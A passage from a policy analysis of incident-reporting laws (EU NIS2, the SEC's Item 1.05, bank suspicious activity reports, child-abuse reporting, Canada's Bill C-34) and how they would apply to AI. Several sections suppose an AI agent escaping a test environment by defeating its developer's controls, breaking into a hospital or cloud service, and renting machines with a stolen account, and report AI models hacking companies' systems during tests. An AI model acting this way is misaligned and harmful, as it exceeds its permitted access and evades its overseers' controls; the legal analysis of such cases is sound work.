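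An attack on a water utility could lead to a death, which is one of the general criteria for deciding whether a cloud provider must report an incident. The criterion doesn't specify whose systems the attack must affect, but the Commission illustrates it with an incident "affecting a relevant entity", here the cloud provider. The criterion therefore probably doesn't cover harm that a customer does elsewhere.

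If the utility complained, the provider would have to check whether it had suffered an incident itself. Its duty would end once it found that its own systems and its other customers' data were intact, even if it had also concluded that nobody controlled the agent.

The provider would have to report if the agent escaped from its rented server and read another customer's data, however few customers were affected, because the provider would suspect a malicious act. The provider would also have to report if the agent gained access to the provider's management systems and could shut down the service from there. It is less clear whether the provider would have to report an agent that rented machines through a stolen customer account, but the theft arguably compromises data related to the service. If the agent used so much computing power that it slowed the service for more than 5% of its EU users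 for over an hour, the provider would have to report the slowdown whatever the cause.

Because of the words "suspectedly malicious", a provider that knows more about an intruder could have a weaker duty to report. A provider that sees only an unknown intruder will suspect malice and report, but one that works out that the intruder is an AI agent pursuing a harmless goal by bad means might conclude that there was no malice. It would then have to report a compromise of data only if it affected more than 5% of users or 1 million of them, or met one of the general criteria. In practice, 24 hours is probably too short for many providers to rule out malice, and in the early warning they have to state only what they suspect.

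A provider that finds a rogue agent attacking outsiders can still report it voluntarily as a cyber threat. The authority would have to process the report and could warn other countries. If the agent also seriously threatened the provider's other customers, NIS2 would require the provider to tell them how to protect themselves, even if it did not require the provider to report the agent to the authority.

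## The SEC rule: disclosure to investors in four business days

US listed companies must publicly disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. They do so under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which companies use to announce major events between regular financial reports. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted the rule in July 2023. Most companies had to comply from 18 December 2023, and smaller ones from 15 June 2024.

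Reports under CIRCIA and NIS2 go to an authority, but a Form 8-K is public, and most of the dispute about the rule is over this public disclosure.

### When the four days begin

The four business days start when the company decides that the incident is material, not when it discovers it. The company must decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovery. In its adopting release, the SEC (2023) gives examples of unreasonable delay, such as a board committee putting off its meeting or a company rewriting its procedures to give staff longer to assess an incident. A company also cannot wait for its investigation to end if it already knows enough to decide, for instance that an intruder has copied large amounts of important data.

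Suppose a retailer discovers an intruder on Monday 1 June 2026, and its executives conclude on Thursday 11 June that the incident is material. The form is due on Wednesday 17 June, 16 days after the discovery. If the executives had concluded this on the first day, the form would have been due on Friday 5 June. Investors who see only the filing date can't tell whether the company decided quickly.

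The SEC wanted to shorten long delays. According to figures it cites for 2021, companies took an average of 42 days to discover a breach and another 80 to disclose it. Item 1.05 doesn't limit the time a company takes to discover a breach, and it sets a fixed limit for only the last part of the time between discovery and disclosure.

### Materiality as a trigger

The SEC applies the same materiality test to cyber incidents as to other company disclosures. The test is how likely a reasonable investor is to find the information important, or whether it would significantly alter the "total mix" of available information. Companies should resolve doubts in favour of investors. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), companies weigh the probability of an uncertain event, such as a lawsuit, against its magnitude, so even an unlikely loss can be material if it is large enough.

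Some companies asked for a numerical threshold, such as a percentage of revenue. The EU sets one for cloud providers, at €500,000 of direct losses. The SEC refused because some serious harms, such as reputational damage, are hard to quantify. Companies must also consider lost customers and possible lawsuits or investigations. An incident can be material before it does any harm, for example if a thief has copied trade secrets and will probably sell them. Several minor intrusions can be material together if they are related.

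Unlike the tests in disease reporting laws, materiality measures how much an incident matters to the company's shareholders, not how dangerous it is to anyone else. The same attack may therefore be material for one company and not for another. A $50 million theft would matter to investors in a company worth $500 million, but the amount alone probably wouldn't make it matter to investors in a company worth $500 billion.

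### What the company must disclose

Companies must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely material impact on them. The SEC had proposed that they also disclose whether the incident was continuing, whether it had compromised data and whether they had fixed the problem, but it dropped these requirements after companies objected that the answers could help attackers. Companies may leave out technical details if disclosing them would hinder their response.

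If some of the required information is not yet available, the company must say so in the form and file an amendment within four business days of obtaining the information.

Microsoft made one of the first filings. On 12 January 2024 it discovered that hackers linked to a foreign state had been reading the email of some employees, including senior executives, since late November. It filed the form on 19 January, four business days later because 15 January was a public holiday. Microsoft would therefore have met the deadline even if it had judged the incident material on the day of discovery.

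But the filing contained no such judgement. Microsoft said that the incident had not had a material impact on its operations, and that it had not yet determined whether the incident was likely to affect its finances. In an amendment on 8 March, the company added that the hackers had used the stolen information to enter some of its source code repositories and internal systems. Investors learned of the intrusion a week after Microsoft did and about eight weeks after it began.

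### Delays for national security

A company can postpone the filing if the US Attorney General tells the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by up to another 30. In extraordinary circumstances, a substantial risk to national security can justify a final delay of up to 60 days. For the retailer above, the three delays together could move the deadline from 17 June to 15 October. A longer delay would need a special order from the SEC.

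Many companies wanted the SEC to allow a delay whenever disclosure might hinder a police investigation. A few suggested a confidential filing that the SEC would publish once the investigation ended. The SEC adopted neither idea, but other agencies may ask the Attorney General to approve a delay.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Landmark SEC rule requires cybersecurity risk and incident disclosures* predicted that the Attorney General would use the power to delay disclosure only in exceptional cases. Banks complain that the power is also hard to use. SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), a letter from a securities industry association and four banking groups, says that a company seeking a delay must promptly give the FBI or another agency detailed information about the incident. The Justice Department and the FBI must then assess the risk before the four business days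 run out, often while the company is still working out what happened.

### Voluntary filings under Item 8.01

Like Microsoft, other companies used Item 1.05 to report incidents they had not found to be material. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, then director of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, said that this could confuse investors, because Item 1.05 is only for material incidents. He encouraged companies to announce other incidents under a different item, such as Item 8.01, which is for events a company chooses to disclose and has no deadline. If the company later decides that the incident is material, it must still file under Item 1.05 within four business days of that decision.

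By SIFMA's count, companies have since made about 50 cyber-related filings under Item 8.01, while filings under Item 1.05 in 2025 fell to less than half the number in 2024. SIFMA's letter describes the roughly 50 filings, made over nearly two years, as a surge, so the total for both items is probably well below the 200 Item 1.05 filings a year that the SEC expected. In 2022, before the rule, companies reported material cyber incidents in 35 of the 71,505 Forms 8-K they filed.

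The banking groups conclude that Item 1.05 is unnecessary because companies are disclosing incidents without it. But the figures would be the same if companies had followed the guidance and moved their immaterial incidents to Item 8.01. In that case, the remaining Item 1.05 filings should be more informative to investors, since companies now use them only for incidents they consider material. The guidance may also have given companies a way to announce an incident early and then put off the decision on materiality. The counts are consistent with each of these explanations, and they omit material incidents that companies never disclosed.

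The letter also argues that the filings are less informative than the SEC promised. Some companies filed before finishing their analysis, or stated in the same form that they expected no material impact. These criticisms of the early filings are fair, but the guidance was meant to correct this problem.

### The case for public disclosure

Managers have a reason to hide an incident, because the share price may fall when investors learn of it. Anyone who buys shares in the meantime pays too much. In a study that the SEC cites, share prices fell by an average of 0.84% relative to those of similar companies in the three days after a company announced a cyberattack. That is an average loss of $495 million per attack, but the companies in the study were worth an average of $58.9 billion, so most listed companies would lose far less.

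One critic of the proposed rule argued that a fall of 0.84% is insignificant for a share whose price normally moves by about 1%. The SEC replied that the figure already accounts for movements in comparable shares. The average effect seems real, but the critic has a point about individual companies, where a fall that small would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuation.

Secrecy also lets employees, suppliers or the attackers profit at other investors' expense by selling the company's shares before the public learns of the attack. A fixed deadline gives them less time to do this, though another critic warned that it might make the announcement date easier for attackers to predict.

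Mandatory disclosure also makes silence more informative. Under a voluntary system, investors can't tell whether a silent company has had no incidents or has hidden one. The SEC argues that, with rare exceptions, silence now means the company has not been aware of a material incident for more than four business days. That claim is slightly too strong, because the company may know about an incident and still be deciding whether it is material.

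Evidence that disclosure prevents harm, rather than just informing investors, comes from state laws that make companies notify people whose personal data has been exposed. The SEC cites *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), in which Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti found that adopting such a law reduced identity theft by 6.1%. People who know of a breach can watch their accounts or freeze their credit, and companies may improve their security to avoid having to send notices. Only the incentive to improve security would carry over fully to Item 1.05, because a Form 8-K need not tell customers whether an intruder has taken their data.

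### The campaign for repeal

Two of the SEC's commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, objected to the rule when it was adopted, according to *The future of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules* (Anagnosti and Llewellyn, 2025). Peirce argued that it exceeded the SEC's authority and could help criminals, and Uyeda argued that it singled out cybersecurity from other risks that might matter more to investors. In November 2023, members of Congress introduced a resolution to overturn the rule, but it failed.

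In May 2025 five financial industry associations, including SIFMA and the American Bankers Association, petitioned the SEC to repeal Item 1.05. They repeated the request in their April 2026 letter responding to the SEC's review of its wider disclosure rules. *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* (Pape, 2026) reports that they were at the same time asking Congress to keep a law on sharing threat information confidentially.

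Opponents of the rule mainly argue that the deadline can expire while the intruder is still in the company's network. Disclosing the incident then alerts the intruder and may attract other attackers. Financial firms must already report cyber incidents confidentially under at least ten federal requirements, which give agencies time to warn other companies before the attackers know they have been detected. Congress also made reports under CIRCIA confidential, and SIFMA argues that the SEC should not override that choice by requiring public disclosure.

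The SEC answers that the two kinds of report have different purposes, and that Item 1.05 requires companies to disclose the consequences of an incident, not the weaknesses that allowed it. A company may also warn other companies and the authorities before it decides whether the incident is material. The SEC accepts that an announcement could still tip off an attacker but considers the risk justified.

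There is little direct evidence on how large that risk is. The SEC cites a 2018 study by Li, No and Wang, who found no sign that companies' disclosures helped hackers plan attacks. But they studied general descriptions of cyber risks, not announcements of attacks in progress, and the SEC acknowledges that such findings may not apply to its rule. The banks' objection seems strongest when many companies share a weakness that nobody has fixed, because even a vague announcement may help other attackers find it. It is weaker for ransomware, since criminals who have demanded money already know the victim has noticed them.

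The banks also fear lawsuits. Investors can sue over a misleading filing, and a company that files early has to describe an incident it does not yet understand. The SEC's limited safe harbour covers fraud claims over a failure to file on time, but not claims over misleading statements. CIRCIA's protections for what a company reports are much broader.

Criminals have also tried to use the rule against their victims. In November 2023 the ransomware gang AlphV complained to the SEC that the software company MeridianLink, which it had attacked, had not disclosed the incident within four business days. The complaint had no legal basis, because companies did not have to comply with Item 1.05 until the following month, and the four days would have run from when MeridianLink decided the incident was material, not from the attack. Such a threat works best against a company that is hiding a material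 incident. A company that has already filed has little to fear, although one that honestly judged an incident immaterial might have to defend its decision.

### Whether the SEC will change the rule

The SEC does not appear to have proposed any change to Item 1.05 by early December 2026, so the rule remains in force. A change is plausible, because the SEC has had a Republican majority since 2025 and its chair, Paul Atkins, wants companies to disclose less information that is immaterial. Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda* lists a proposal to "rationalize disclosure practices", which the SEC planned for October. LexBlog's *What's New on the SEC Reg Flex Agenda* (2026) notes that this may include revisions to Regulation S-K, which requires companies to describe each year how they manage cyber risks but does not contain Item 1.05. A November proposal concerned executive pay,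 according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026).

The SEC brought 71% fewer actions against public companies in fiscal year 2026, according to *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins* (Randall, 2026). That figure covers all kinds of violation, but a company that delays its decision on materiality probably has less reason to worry about enforcement than it did in 2023.

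### When a company's AI agent breaks into someone else's systems

The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised occurrence "on or conducted through" a company's information systems that jeopardises those systems or the information on them. This includes systems the company uses but does not own, such as a rented cloud server. The SEC also counts accidents as unauthorised, so an incident does not require a malicious human. An AI agent's actions could therefore qualify without the developer having to decide whether an agent can have malicious intent.

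The definition covers only incidents that endanger the company's own systems or data. The table shows how it would apply to a listed AI developer whose agent exceeds its instructions. Even if an incident meets the definition, the developer would have to disclose it only if it was material.

| What the agent does | Is it a cybersecurity incident for the developer? |
|---|---|
| Disables the developer's security controls and copies its unreleased model | Yes |
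| Breaks into a cloud service that stores the developer's data, and puts the data at risk | Yes |
| Uses the developer's servers to break into a hospital, without endangering the developer's own systems | Probably not |
| Escapes from a test environment by defeating the developer's controls, then breaks into a hospital | The escape probably is, but the break-in alone probably is not |

In the third case, the agent acts through the developer's systems, but the data it endangers belongs to the hospital, so Item 1.05 would probably not apply even if the resulting lawsuits were large enough to matter to the developer's investors. The fourth case is harder because the escape and the break-in might form a "series of related unauthorized occurrences", which the definition treats as one incident. The developer would then have a stronger reason to include the lawsuits when judging materiality.

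These questions became more practical when Anthropic went public in November 2026. Two months earlier, Merken and Scarcella had noted Anthropic's report that some of its Claude models hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. If a similar incident happened now, Anthropic would face the four-business-day deadline only if the incident endangered its own systems or data and Anthropic judged it material.

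Other securities rules might still require Anthropic to mention such an event, for example if leaving it out would make a statement in its quarterly report misleading. It could also announce the event voluntarily under Item 8.01. But no SEC rule sets a deadline specifically for incidents caused by a company's AI. According to SIFMA, Atkins declined in December 2025 to require specific disclosures about AI risks.

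A cloud provider that only rented a server to the agent would have nothing to disclose under Item 1.05, because its own systems and data were never in danger. The hospital's owner would have to disclose the break-in if it was a listed company and judged the incident material. Materiality depends on a company's size, so a small listed victim might have to disclose a break-in that would not be material to a much larger developer, even if the definition covered it.

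## Banks and online hosts that must report what their customers do

US banks must monitor their customers' transactions and report suspicious ones to the government. US online hosts must report child sexual abuse material they know is on their services, but federal law doesn't require them to look for it. Both duties concern what customers do, whereas CIRCIA, NIS2 and the SEC rule mostly concern a company's own incidents.

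### Suspicious activity reports

Banks must send suspicious activity reports (SARs) to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau. FinCEN's *Amendment to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations; Requirement To Report Suspicious Transactions* has required this since 1996. Casinos, securities brokers, some insurers and money services businesses now have similar duties, and cryptocurrency exchanges generally count as money services businesses. A payment processor is usually exempt if it only passes buyers' money to a shop under a contract with that shop.

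The current rule, eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, requires banks to report any suspicious transaction relevant to a possible violation of law. According to America's Credit Unions' *FinCEN Issues Frequently Asked Questions to Clarify SAR Requirements*, the duty applies when a transaction involves at least $5,000 and the institution "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" certain things about it, including that the money comes from crime, that the customer designed the transaction to evade reporting rules, or that the transaction is unusual for the customer and the bank can find no reasonable explanation. For most money services businesses, the threshold is $2,000.

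The phrase "reason to suspect" makes this duty stricter than a doctor's, because a bank breaks the duty if it overlooks obvious signs of money laundering. Banks must also run programmes to look for such signs, usually with software that flags unusual transactions for staff to review.

A bank must file a report within 30 calendar days of first detecting facts that may justify one. Under the rule of the FDIC, the agency that insures bank deposits, a bank that has not identified a suspect can delay filing for another 30 days to identify one. Money services businesses have 30 days in every case, according to the eCFR.

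Suppose a bank's software flags an account on 2 March, and on 20 March an analyst concludes that the payments look like money laundering. Regulators count from the analyst's conclusion, not the software's alert, so the SAR is due by 19 April, or by 19 May if the bank has no suspect. If the activity continues, the bank can cover each further 90 days in one report, due 30 days after those 90 days end. These deadlines are much longer than those for measles or ransomware, probably because SARs mostly help investigators build cases from financial records, which will still exist a month later.

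If a violation needs immediate attention, for example because it is still going on, the bank must telephone law enforcement at once and also file the SAR on time. Like California's disease rules, the law combines an immediate phone call with a slower written report, but it leaves the bank to decide which cases are urgent.

The bank must not tell the customer that it has filed a SAR, since a warning would give a criminal time to move the money. This secrecy can leave innocent customers with no explanation for a frozen payment. On 2 September 2026 FinCEN and the banking regulators issued a joint statement on what banks can say, which Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) summarises. A bank may ask where money came from, or say that it has restricted an account because of possible fraud, as long as it does not reveal that a SAR exists.

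A broad safe harbour protects the bank from lawsuits over filing the report and over not telling the customer about it. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the bank must have acted in good faith.

### How many reports investigators use

Financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023, or roughly 12,600 a day. That is more than a hundred times as many as CISA could expect under CIRCIA.

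Banks rarely hear what happened to a report. In a 2018 survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, the median bank received follow-up inquiries from law enforcement on 4% of its SARs. However, the Government Accountability Office estimated in 2020 that 72% of the relevant staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used SARs or other Bank Secrecy Act reports in their work from 2015 to 2018.

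Both figures can be right. Investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank, so the 4% understates how many reports they use. The 72% is a percentage of people, not reports, so a small fraction of the reports could account for it.

SARs are also useful in bulk, like disease statistics, because together they can show patterns on a scale that no single bank could see. In September 2026, FinCEN published an analysis of investment scams involving digital assets, based on 33,904 reports covering about $12.7 billion in suspicious activity.

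### Why heavy fines can make reports less useful

Takáts argues in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) that heavy fines for failing to report make banks report too much. A bank knows more about its customers than the government does, and its reports help only if they pick out the most suspicious transactions. If the fine for missing a crime is large enough, the bank protects itself by reporting nearly every transaction, and the government learns little about which ones deserve attention.

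In a simplified version of the argument, let *p* be the probability that a transaction is criminal, *F* the fine the bank expects if it fails to report a criminal one, and *c* the cost of filing a report. The bank saves money by reporting whenever *p* × *F* is greater than *c*, so it reports every transaction for which *p* exceeds *c*/*F*, a threshold that falls as the fine rises.

Suppose a report costs $100 and a bank has 100,000 unusual transactions. Of these, 1,000 have a 50% chance of being criminal, 9,000 have a 5% chance and 90,000 have a 0.2% chance. Investigators have time to check 1,000 reports and can't tell which are more likely to involve crime.

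| Expected fine for a missed crime | Bank reports if the chance of crime exceeds | Reports | Crimes among the reports | Crimes that investigators find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| $10,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 950 | 95 |
| $100,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 | 1,130 | 11 |

The reports include more than twice as many crimes with the highest fine as with the lowest, but investigators find only 11 of them. Takáts suggests lower fines or a fee for each report. In the example, a fee of $9,900 would bring the threshold back to 10% even with the highest fine. But a fee might discourage a few reports that investigators would want, and governments would find it awkward to charge banks for obeying the law.

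Takáts found US data consistent with the theory, though filings also rose for other reasons, such as wider legal duties after the attacks of September 2001 and better monitoring software. The argument applies best to investigators looking for new leads, because those searching the database for a known suspect lose little from the millions of other reports. SARs also contain a written explanation, which helps investigators sort them. But each weak report puts a probably innocent customer in a police database, and the customer can't find out.

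### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

FinCEN has moved in the direction Takáts recommends. In October 2025 it published answers to frequently asked questions about SARs, which a Treasury official said were meant to "de-prioritize low-value activity" (FinCEN, 2025). A cash deposit just under the $10,000 limit for automatic reporting doesn't require a SAR unless the bank has reason to suspect that the customer is avoiding the limit. Banks don't have to review a customer again just because they have filed a SAR. They also don't have to record why they decided not to file one, a practice FinCEN had previously encouraged, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*.

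In April 2026 FinCEN and three banking regulators proposed that banks focus their programmes on higher-risk customers, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. Under the Federal Reserve's proposal, supervisors would act on "significant or systemic" failures, not isolated or technical ones. This would lower the fine a bank expects for missing a single transaction, which drives over-reporting in Takáts's model.

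FinCEN still imposes large penalties for deliberate violations. In August it fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, its largest Bank Secrecy Act penalty against a securities broker, for wilful failures. Fines for wilful failures should cause less over-reporting, because a bank doesn't risk one by making an honest mistake about one customer.

FinCEN has also abandoned plans to collect more information. In October 2026 it dropped a rule on cryptocurrency mixers, which pool users' coins to hide who owns which, and a 2020 proposal on wallets that users control without an exchange (Pape 2026, *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware*). In November it withdrew another 2020 proposal, which would have lowered the threshold for recording who sends money across the US border and applied the requirements to cryptocurrency (Law360, *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping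 Plan*). Since August, US companies have been permanently exempt from telling FinCEN who owns them. A payment provider that became suspicious of an agent's account would therefore have fewer official records to check.

### Financial firms' own incidents

Financial firms must report problems with their own systems much sooner than problems with their customers. A US bank must notify its main federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that an incident has materially disrupted its operations or is reasonably likely to. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, firms must report an incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. A firm that takes more than 24 hours to classify an incident as major still has four hours from that point to report it. An intermediate report is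 due within 72 hours of the first, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one.

### Online hosts and the absence of a duty to search

Section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code requires online services, including social media and cloud storage, to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit organisation that passes the reports to the police. Once a company has actual knowledge of the material, it must report it "as soon as reasonably possible", with no limit in hours. It must preserve what it reported for a year. The largest services can be fined up to $850,000 for a first knowing and wilful failure to report.

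The statute expressly does not require companies to monitor their users or search for this material, so companies under the same duty can file very different numbers of reports. In 2023 Facebook filed about 17.8 million and Apple filed 267. Facebook scans uploads for copies of known images, while Apple had abandoned a plan to do so for photos in its cloud storage. Their services differ in other ways, but that could hardly explain a ratio of more than 60,000 to one. A duty to report only known material works only if companies choose to search for it, because a company that does not search can lawfully file almost no reports.

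Congress left out a duty to search partly because of the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. Police normally need a warrant to read someone's email. The amendment doesn't restrict a private company that searches its own service for its own reasons. But if a law compelled the company to search, a court might treat it as an agent of the government. Its searches would probably need warrants, and judges could exclude whatever it found from a trial. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated railway companies' drug tests as government searches because federal rules required or strongly encouraged them, although it upheld the tests as reasonable.

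In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a federal appeals court held that the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) conducted a government search when it opened an email that AOL had reported. AOL's software compared attachments with digital fingerprints of known abuse images and matched one of four images in an email from Walter Ackerman. AOL forwarded the email with all four attachments to NCMEC, where an analyst opened everything without a warrant. The court reasoned that NCMEC was a governmental entity, or at least acted as the government's agent, and that the analyst saw more than AOL had. The court later let prosecutors use the evidence under an exception for officials who act in good faith.

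Nobody in that appeal disputed AOL's right to scan the email, since the court could treat AOL as a private party. If the law had required the scan, Ackerman could have challenged the match, on which every later step depended. Other appeals courts have held that a duty to report doesn't by itself make a company the government's agent. Congress can therefore safely require companies to report what they find, but if it required them to search, prosecutors could lose the cases the searches were meant to produce.

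The same reasoning slows the handling of reports. In *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) found that investigators may need a warrant to open a file unless the platform has stated that an employee viewed it. They also found that police receive far more reports than they can investigate and struggle to pick out the urgent ones. NCMEC received 20.5 million reports in 2024, so over-reporting can happen without heavy fines or a duty to search.

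Banks, unlike online hosts, must monitor what their customers do. The difference is largely constitutional, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that customers have no Fourth Amendment protection for the records their bank keeps about them. A cloud customer's billing records seem closer to bank records, while the files on a rented server seem closer to email. The Court has since limited the reasoning in *Miller*, notably for mobile phone location data in 2018, so lawmakers couldn't be certain that courts would uphold even a duty to monitor account records.

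US hosts may also warn the authorities about some other dangers. The Stored Communications Act allows a service, but does not oblige it, to disclose a user's messages to the government if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires the disclosure.

### Threats to life under EU law

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety. A host that becomes aware of information giving rise to such a suspicion must "promptly" inform the police or judicial authorities of the country concerned and provide all the relevant information it has. If it doesn't know which country that is, it can report to the authorities where it is established or to Europol, the EU's police agency.

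A host must report on suspicion alone, as a doctor must with measles, and the suspected crime may be one that is likely but has not yet happened. The article applies to hosts of any size, including cloud providers and social networks, but it does not cover most fraud or data theft. If a cloud provider learned that a rented server was disabling a hospital's equipment, it might have to report this under the article, but it usually would not have to under NIS2 if its own services were unharmed.

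Article 8 of the same law bars EU countries from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store or look for illegal activity. Hosts' duties under EU law are therefore nearly the same as under the US statute. They must report what they know but need not search, though the EU duty covers more crimes. The law doesn't define "promptly" in hours, which gives a host time to check a doubtful threat but makes it harder to prove that a report was late. The maximum fine for breaking the rules is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service is unsettled.

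### The US proposal to identify foreign cloud customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required companies that rent out computing power to identify their foreign customers, somewhat as banks do, and to report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

A provider would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, source of payment and internet addresses, and have a procedure for verifying the customer's identity. It would also have had to ensure that foreign resellers of its services did the same. US customers would have been exempt, but the provider would first have had to establish that they were American.

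Providers would have had to report a training run within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. The proposal left the technical definition of a large model to a later notice. A provider can usually see how many chips a customer has rented and for how long, but it may not know whether the customer is training a model, let alone what the model will be able to do.

The proposal was based on two presidential orders, Donald Trump's of January 2021 on customer identification and Joe Biden's of October 2023 on AI training. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. The 2021 order remained in effect, but the Commerce Department does not appear to have finalised the identification rule by early December 2026.

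Even a final rule would have had large gaps. A customer who wanted to stay anonymous could have rented from a foreign company that didn't resell an American service, or used a stolen American identity. Identification would still have helped investigators after an incident, because a report is more useful when the account has a real name attached.

### What model providers disclose about their customers

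Section 2258A also applies to AI companies when users upload abuse images or ask a model to produce them. OpenAI sent NCMEC 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, up from 947 in the first half of 2024. More users, new ways to upload images and better detection could each have contributed, so the increase doesn't measure how much abuse grew.

Model providers otherwise decide what to disclose about customers who misuse their models. OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on hackers, fraudsters and propagandists whose accounts they have closed. OpenAI described more than 40 networks of such users between February 2024 and October 2025.

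Anthropic's account of a spying campaign shows how such a disclosure can work without a deadline. In mid-September 2025 the company noticed that hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, were using its coding agent against about 30 organisations. Over the next ten days it closed accounts, warned victims and contacted the authorities. It published its findings on 13 November, so the people who most needed the information apparently received it well before the public did. But no law set the order or timing of these steps, and outsiders can't tell how many similar cases a company has kept to itself.

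### Canada's debate over alerting the police

The question of whether AI companies should have to report dangerous users became urgent in Canada after a mass shooting. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT conversations several times in June 2025. Employees debated whether to tell the police, but managers decided the conversations fell below the company's threshold and only banned the account, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised for not alerting the police, DW reports.

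On 26 February OpenAI's vice president of global policy set out changes in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). The company promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police and better detection of people who repeatedly break its rules on violence (Reuters, *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures*, 2026). According to The Logic, it also wrote that it would refer the banned account to the police under its new protocol. The minister then announced that OpenAI would review older cases by the same standard, but a company spokesperson did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

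Supporters of a legal duty to report point to banks and health professionals. CIPPIC, an internet law clinic at the University of Ottawa, argues that institutions should not set their own reporting standards when public safety is at risk, especially if they face no consequences for ignoring them. British Columbia has asked for a national threshold at which platforms must report credible threats of violence.

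Opponents expect mandatory reporting to produce too many reports. *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that a company sees only fragments of text and would refer ambiguous cases to be safe, leaving the police to find the missing context. Geist (2026), a law professor, recalls that critics also warned of over-reporting and surveillance of lawful speech in 2021, when the Canadian government consulted the public on making platforms monitor users and report to the police within tight deadlines.

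The objection has some merit, because people who plan attacks are so rare. Suppose ten million people use a chatbot and ten of them are planning one. If the company flags nine of the ten and also one in 10,000 of the other users, the police receive about 1,009 reports, and fewer than 1% concern a real plan. The police also can't test for an intention to kill the way a health department can test a patient for measles.

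But the police in Tumbler Ridge already knew about the attacker's mental-health crises and the guns in the home, CIGI notes, while OpenAI had only the conversations. CIGI presents this as a reason for caution about reporting duties. It is also an argument for them, since a report would have let the police combine the conversations with what they already knew, as health authorities combine a doctor's report with a laboratory's.

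A reporting duty with the wrong threshold would have changed nothing. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, told 620 CKRM that a legal standard might differ little from the policy OpenAI says it already had. She favours a narrow duty, but one that covers serious threats even when they are not imminent. The length of the deadline hardly mattered in this case, because OpenAI had eight months between the ban and the attack. Even the 30 days a bank has to file a SAR would have been short enough if the law had required a report.

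Bill C-34, which the government introduced on 10 June 2026, would not require operators to alert the police. If a chatbot user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the service would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff. Operators would also have to publish any criteria they use to decide whether to notify the police, and how many times they do so. A review after five years would consider whether to make notification compulsory. Geist (2026) approves of this approach in *Everything All At Once* because he thinks compulsory reporting would damage privacy and encourage companies to watch their users.

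The bill appears to contain no general duty to search for harmful content, according to the law firm Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance*. A new Digital Safety Commission could issue guidance on when services should contact the police (GALA's *New Digital Safety Regime Raises the Bar for Social Media Platforms*). Penalties for breaking the law's duties could reach C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and more for offences that go to court (McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34*, 2026). A company that published a very high threshold for calling the police, and followed it, would probably comply with the transparency duty. But outsiders could compare its threshold and numbers with those of its rivals, and Parliament would have some evidence when it reviewed the law.

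British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, told Global News that the bill fell short of the national threshold the province wanted. In September the province sued OpenAI in California, and Sharma said the company had refused to hand over the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Later that month, after media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the attacker, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn. He did not make clear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a separate law, according to Karadeglija (2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*).

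The bill was still before a House of Commons committee on 5 December 2026, with one day of public testimony left and amendments due in the new year. The minister responsible has said he is open to changes, though MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) expresses doubt that he means it. The governing Liberals have a majority, so a duty to alert the police is unlikely to be added to the bill without his support.

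## Reporting deadlines in laws for AI developers

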